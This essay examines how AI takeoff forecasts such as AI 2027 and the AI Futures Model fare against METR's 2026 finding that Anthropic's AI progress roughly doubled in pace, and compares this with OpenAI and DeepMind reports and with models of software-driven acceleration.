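The forecasters had also been grading *AI 2027* against events. In April, the world seemed to be moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the scenario's central variable, the speed-up from AI, was five months ahead of schedule. The earlier grades combined many predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the November estimate.

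Their estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast follows from METR's figures. METR found that one index was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which added to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7. Under the August model, a speed-up that large was very unlikely, so this is a rare case of a model in this field failing a test that its builders could not have fitted it to in advance.

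The forecasters responded with several methods. They extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. A toy model by Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain itself, and a takeoff model is largely meant to determine whether it can. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they could share an error.

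The authors expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They examined their model's parameters and equations to find out why it had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They changed their forecast in response to new evidence before anyone knew what that evidence implied about the model.

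Selecting only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by a much lower figure, and the model had many more runs at lower speed-ups. Suppose, for illustration, that before the report 4% of runs had a speed-up around 1.7, 30% had one around 1.3 and the rest had one around 1.1. Suppose also that, compared with a true value of 1.7, METR would be 40% as likely to report what it did if the truth were 1.3, and 10% as likely if it were 1.1. Weighting the runs by these likelihoods puts 18% of the probability on 1.7 and more than half on 1.3. The selected runs show what follows if METR's central estimate is right, but a forecast should use the weighted runs.

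### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November update is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the study, four researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with far better access than earlier outside researchers had. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews.

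METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes much of the public text. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 its scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter, because an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

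The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is the better estimate and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3, and the August model looks much less wrong.

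METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, but thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. Evidence from people's own reports is suggestive but weak. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls on its messaging system that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Interviewees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

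Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In his full statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

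Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no payment from AI companies and now requires staff in that position to withdraw. For the forecasts, the conflict of interest seems less serious than the missing data, since an independent group would also have had to choose among the same interpretations.

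Other critics offer different causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up, it may have made an unusually large one-time increase in training compute, or its models may have learned general skills that help on many tests. Todd doubted the remaining explanation, that AI had made the researchers much more productive. METR's later data are evidence against a temporary boost from compute, but catching up is harder to rule out, particularly given the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

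Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This need not contradict METR, which confidently ruled out only training compute as the cause. More staff or computing power for experiments could also raise the pace. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

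### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading companies reported much smaller effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks after METR's study, describes heavy use of agents but only a modest change in the growth of capabilities. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024.

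The agents themselves improved much more than that. Between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the newest models. This roughly fits the pattern of a bottleneck, where some parts of the work speed up a great deal while the whole speeds up a little. But staff change which tasks they hand over as agents get better, so the success rates don't measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

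Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

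The FTM's equation for automation shows why such a company might see no acceleration. If AI had fully taken over 12% of research tasks, the equation gives a boost to research by a factor of 1.14 to 1.47. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace would rise by about 7% to 23%. An increase that small could be hidden in a noisy index with only a few models a year. This is only an illustration, because code changes are not the same as research tasks. Still, DeepMind's result is compatible with models in which most of the acceleration comes near full automation.

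In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The remark seems to conflict with the October finding, and DeepMind's situation may have changed in between. But AI can also contribute a lot without speeding up progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed by 20% because improvements are getting harder to find, AI that makes research 25% more productive keeps progress exactly on trend.

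The choice of company therefore matters to a modeller. The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI project, while the FTM covers the whole world. Setting either model's parameters from whichever company shows the greatest speed-up is risky, because the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high.

Naam takes the company data as evidence against forecasts based on time horizons. At an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment to the OpenAI figure for faulty or ambiguous tasks. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

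A constant gap of that size need not delay the Automated Coder, because forecasters can set the required horizon in benchmark terms and allow for messier real work. A growing gap would be a problem, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmark horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The August shift from time horizons to coding uplift avoids part of this problem, but it relies on surveys of people who may misjudge their own speed.

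### What a speed-up of two can settle

Suppose that METR's central estimate is right and that software would account for half of AI progress without AI's help. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast, because all the extra progress has to come from software.

This is hard to reconcile with METR's simplified model, in which automating a share $f$ of research tasks speeds up software progress by $(1/(1-f))^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is at most 0.35. A speed-up of 2.4 would require AI to have automated at least 92% of research tasks, and an overall speed-up of 1.3 would require about 74%. Since people at Anthropic say that AI still mainly assists them, either extra labour has higher returns than in the model or the model leaves out some way that AI helps.

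Davidson and Houlden's equations can produce the same speed-up more easily. At their median values, it would take either 19 times as many researchers or the same researchers thinking about six times as fast. The 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would also be enough if it worked like faster thinking. In that case, software progress would be 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast, a little above METR's estimate. The polls are weak evidence, so this agreement gives the equations little support.

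METR's estimate would also rule out one possible bottleneck, in which labour and computing power have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In that case, unlimited labour can only double research effort. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated effort, software progress 2.4 times as fast requires 4.3 times as much effective research effort.

It can't distinguish an elasticity of 0.83 from one of 1, though. An elasticity of 0.83 would require about 35 times as much labour and an elasticity of 1 about 19 times, and nobody can measure effective AI labour precisely enough to tell which is right. Yet at 0.83, software progress on fixed hardware can never go more than about eight times as fast, while at 1 it has no such limit. METR saw no important bottleneck likely to appear within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study, and it was not confident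 in the conclusion.

The estimate is almost no evidence about the chance of a jump, because even if that chance were 2% a year, a single year would pass without one 98% of the time. METR found that the scores rose more steeply from October 2025, whereas a jump would have raised them all at once. The public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but thezvi argues that the unreleased models no longer fit that pattern. This is another reason to include changes of pace in a simulation.

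The speed-up says least about $r$, the parameter that decides whether progress accelerates after full automation. Let $R_1$ be the amount of research with AI's help and $R_0$ the amount without it, at the same level of software $S$. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the speed-up is

$$\frac{a\,R_1^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}}{a\,R_0^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_0}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The term with $\beta$ cancels, but $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$ still depends on $\beta$. Two models can therefore give the same estimate of how much AI helps today and have very different values of $r$.

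The table compares two such models. In both, $p$ is 0.3 and AI currently makes software progress 2.4 times as fast as without AI. Full automation raises this to eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Computing power stays fixed and software has no upper limit.

| | $\beta$ = 0.5, $r$ = 0.6 | $\beta$ = 0.125, $r$ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software today | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
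| First doubling after full automation | 11 days | 11 days |
| First ten doublings | 7.6 months | 2.3 months |
| First 20 doublings | 38 months | 3 months |

A forecaster could not choose between these models from today's speed-up alone. The first weeks after full automation would not help much either, because the second doubling takes 13 days in one model and 10 in the other.

A longer record could help researchers estimate $\beta$, which affects the pace of progress over time because each improvement becomes harder to find. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in earlier years, but a researcher would need to know how fast staff numbers, computing power for experiments and AI labour had grown along with software efficiency. A rise in the speed-up from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is not enough to estimate $\beta$, since it could come entirely from AI taking over more tasks. METR saw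 data on several of these inputs, but the public version of its report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.
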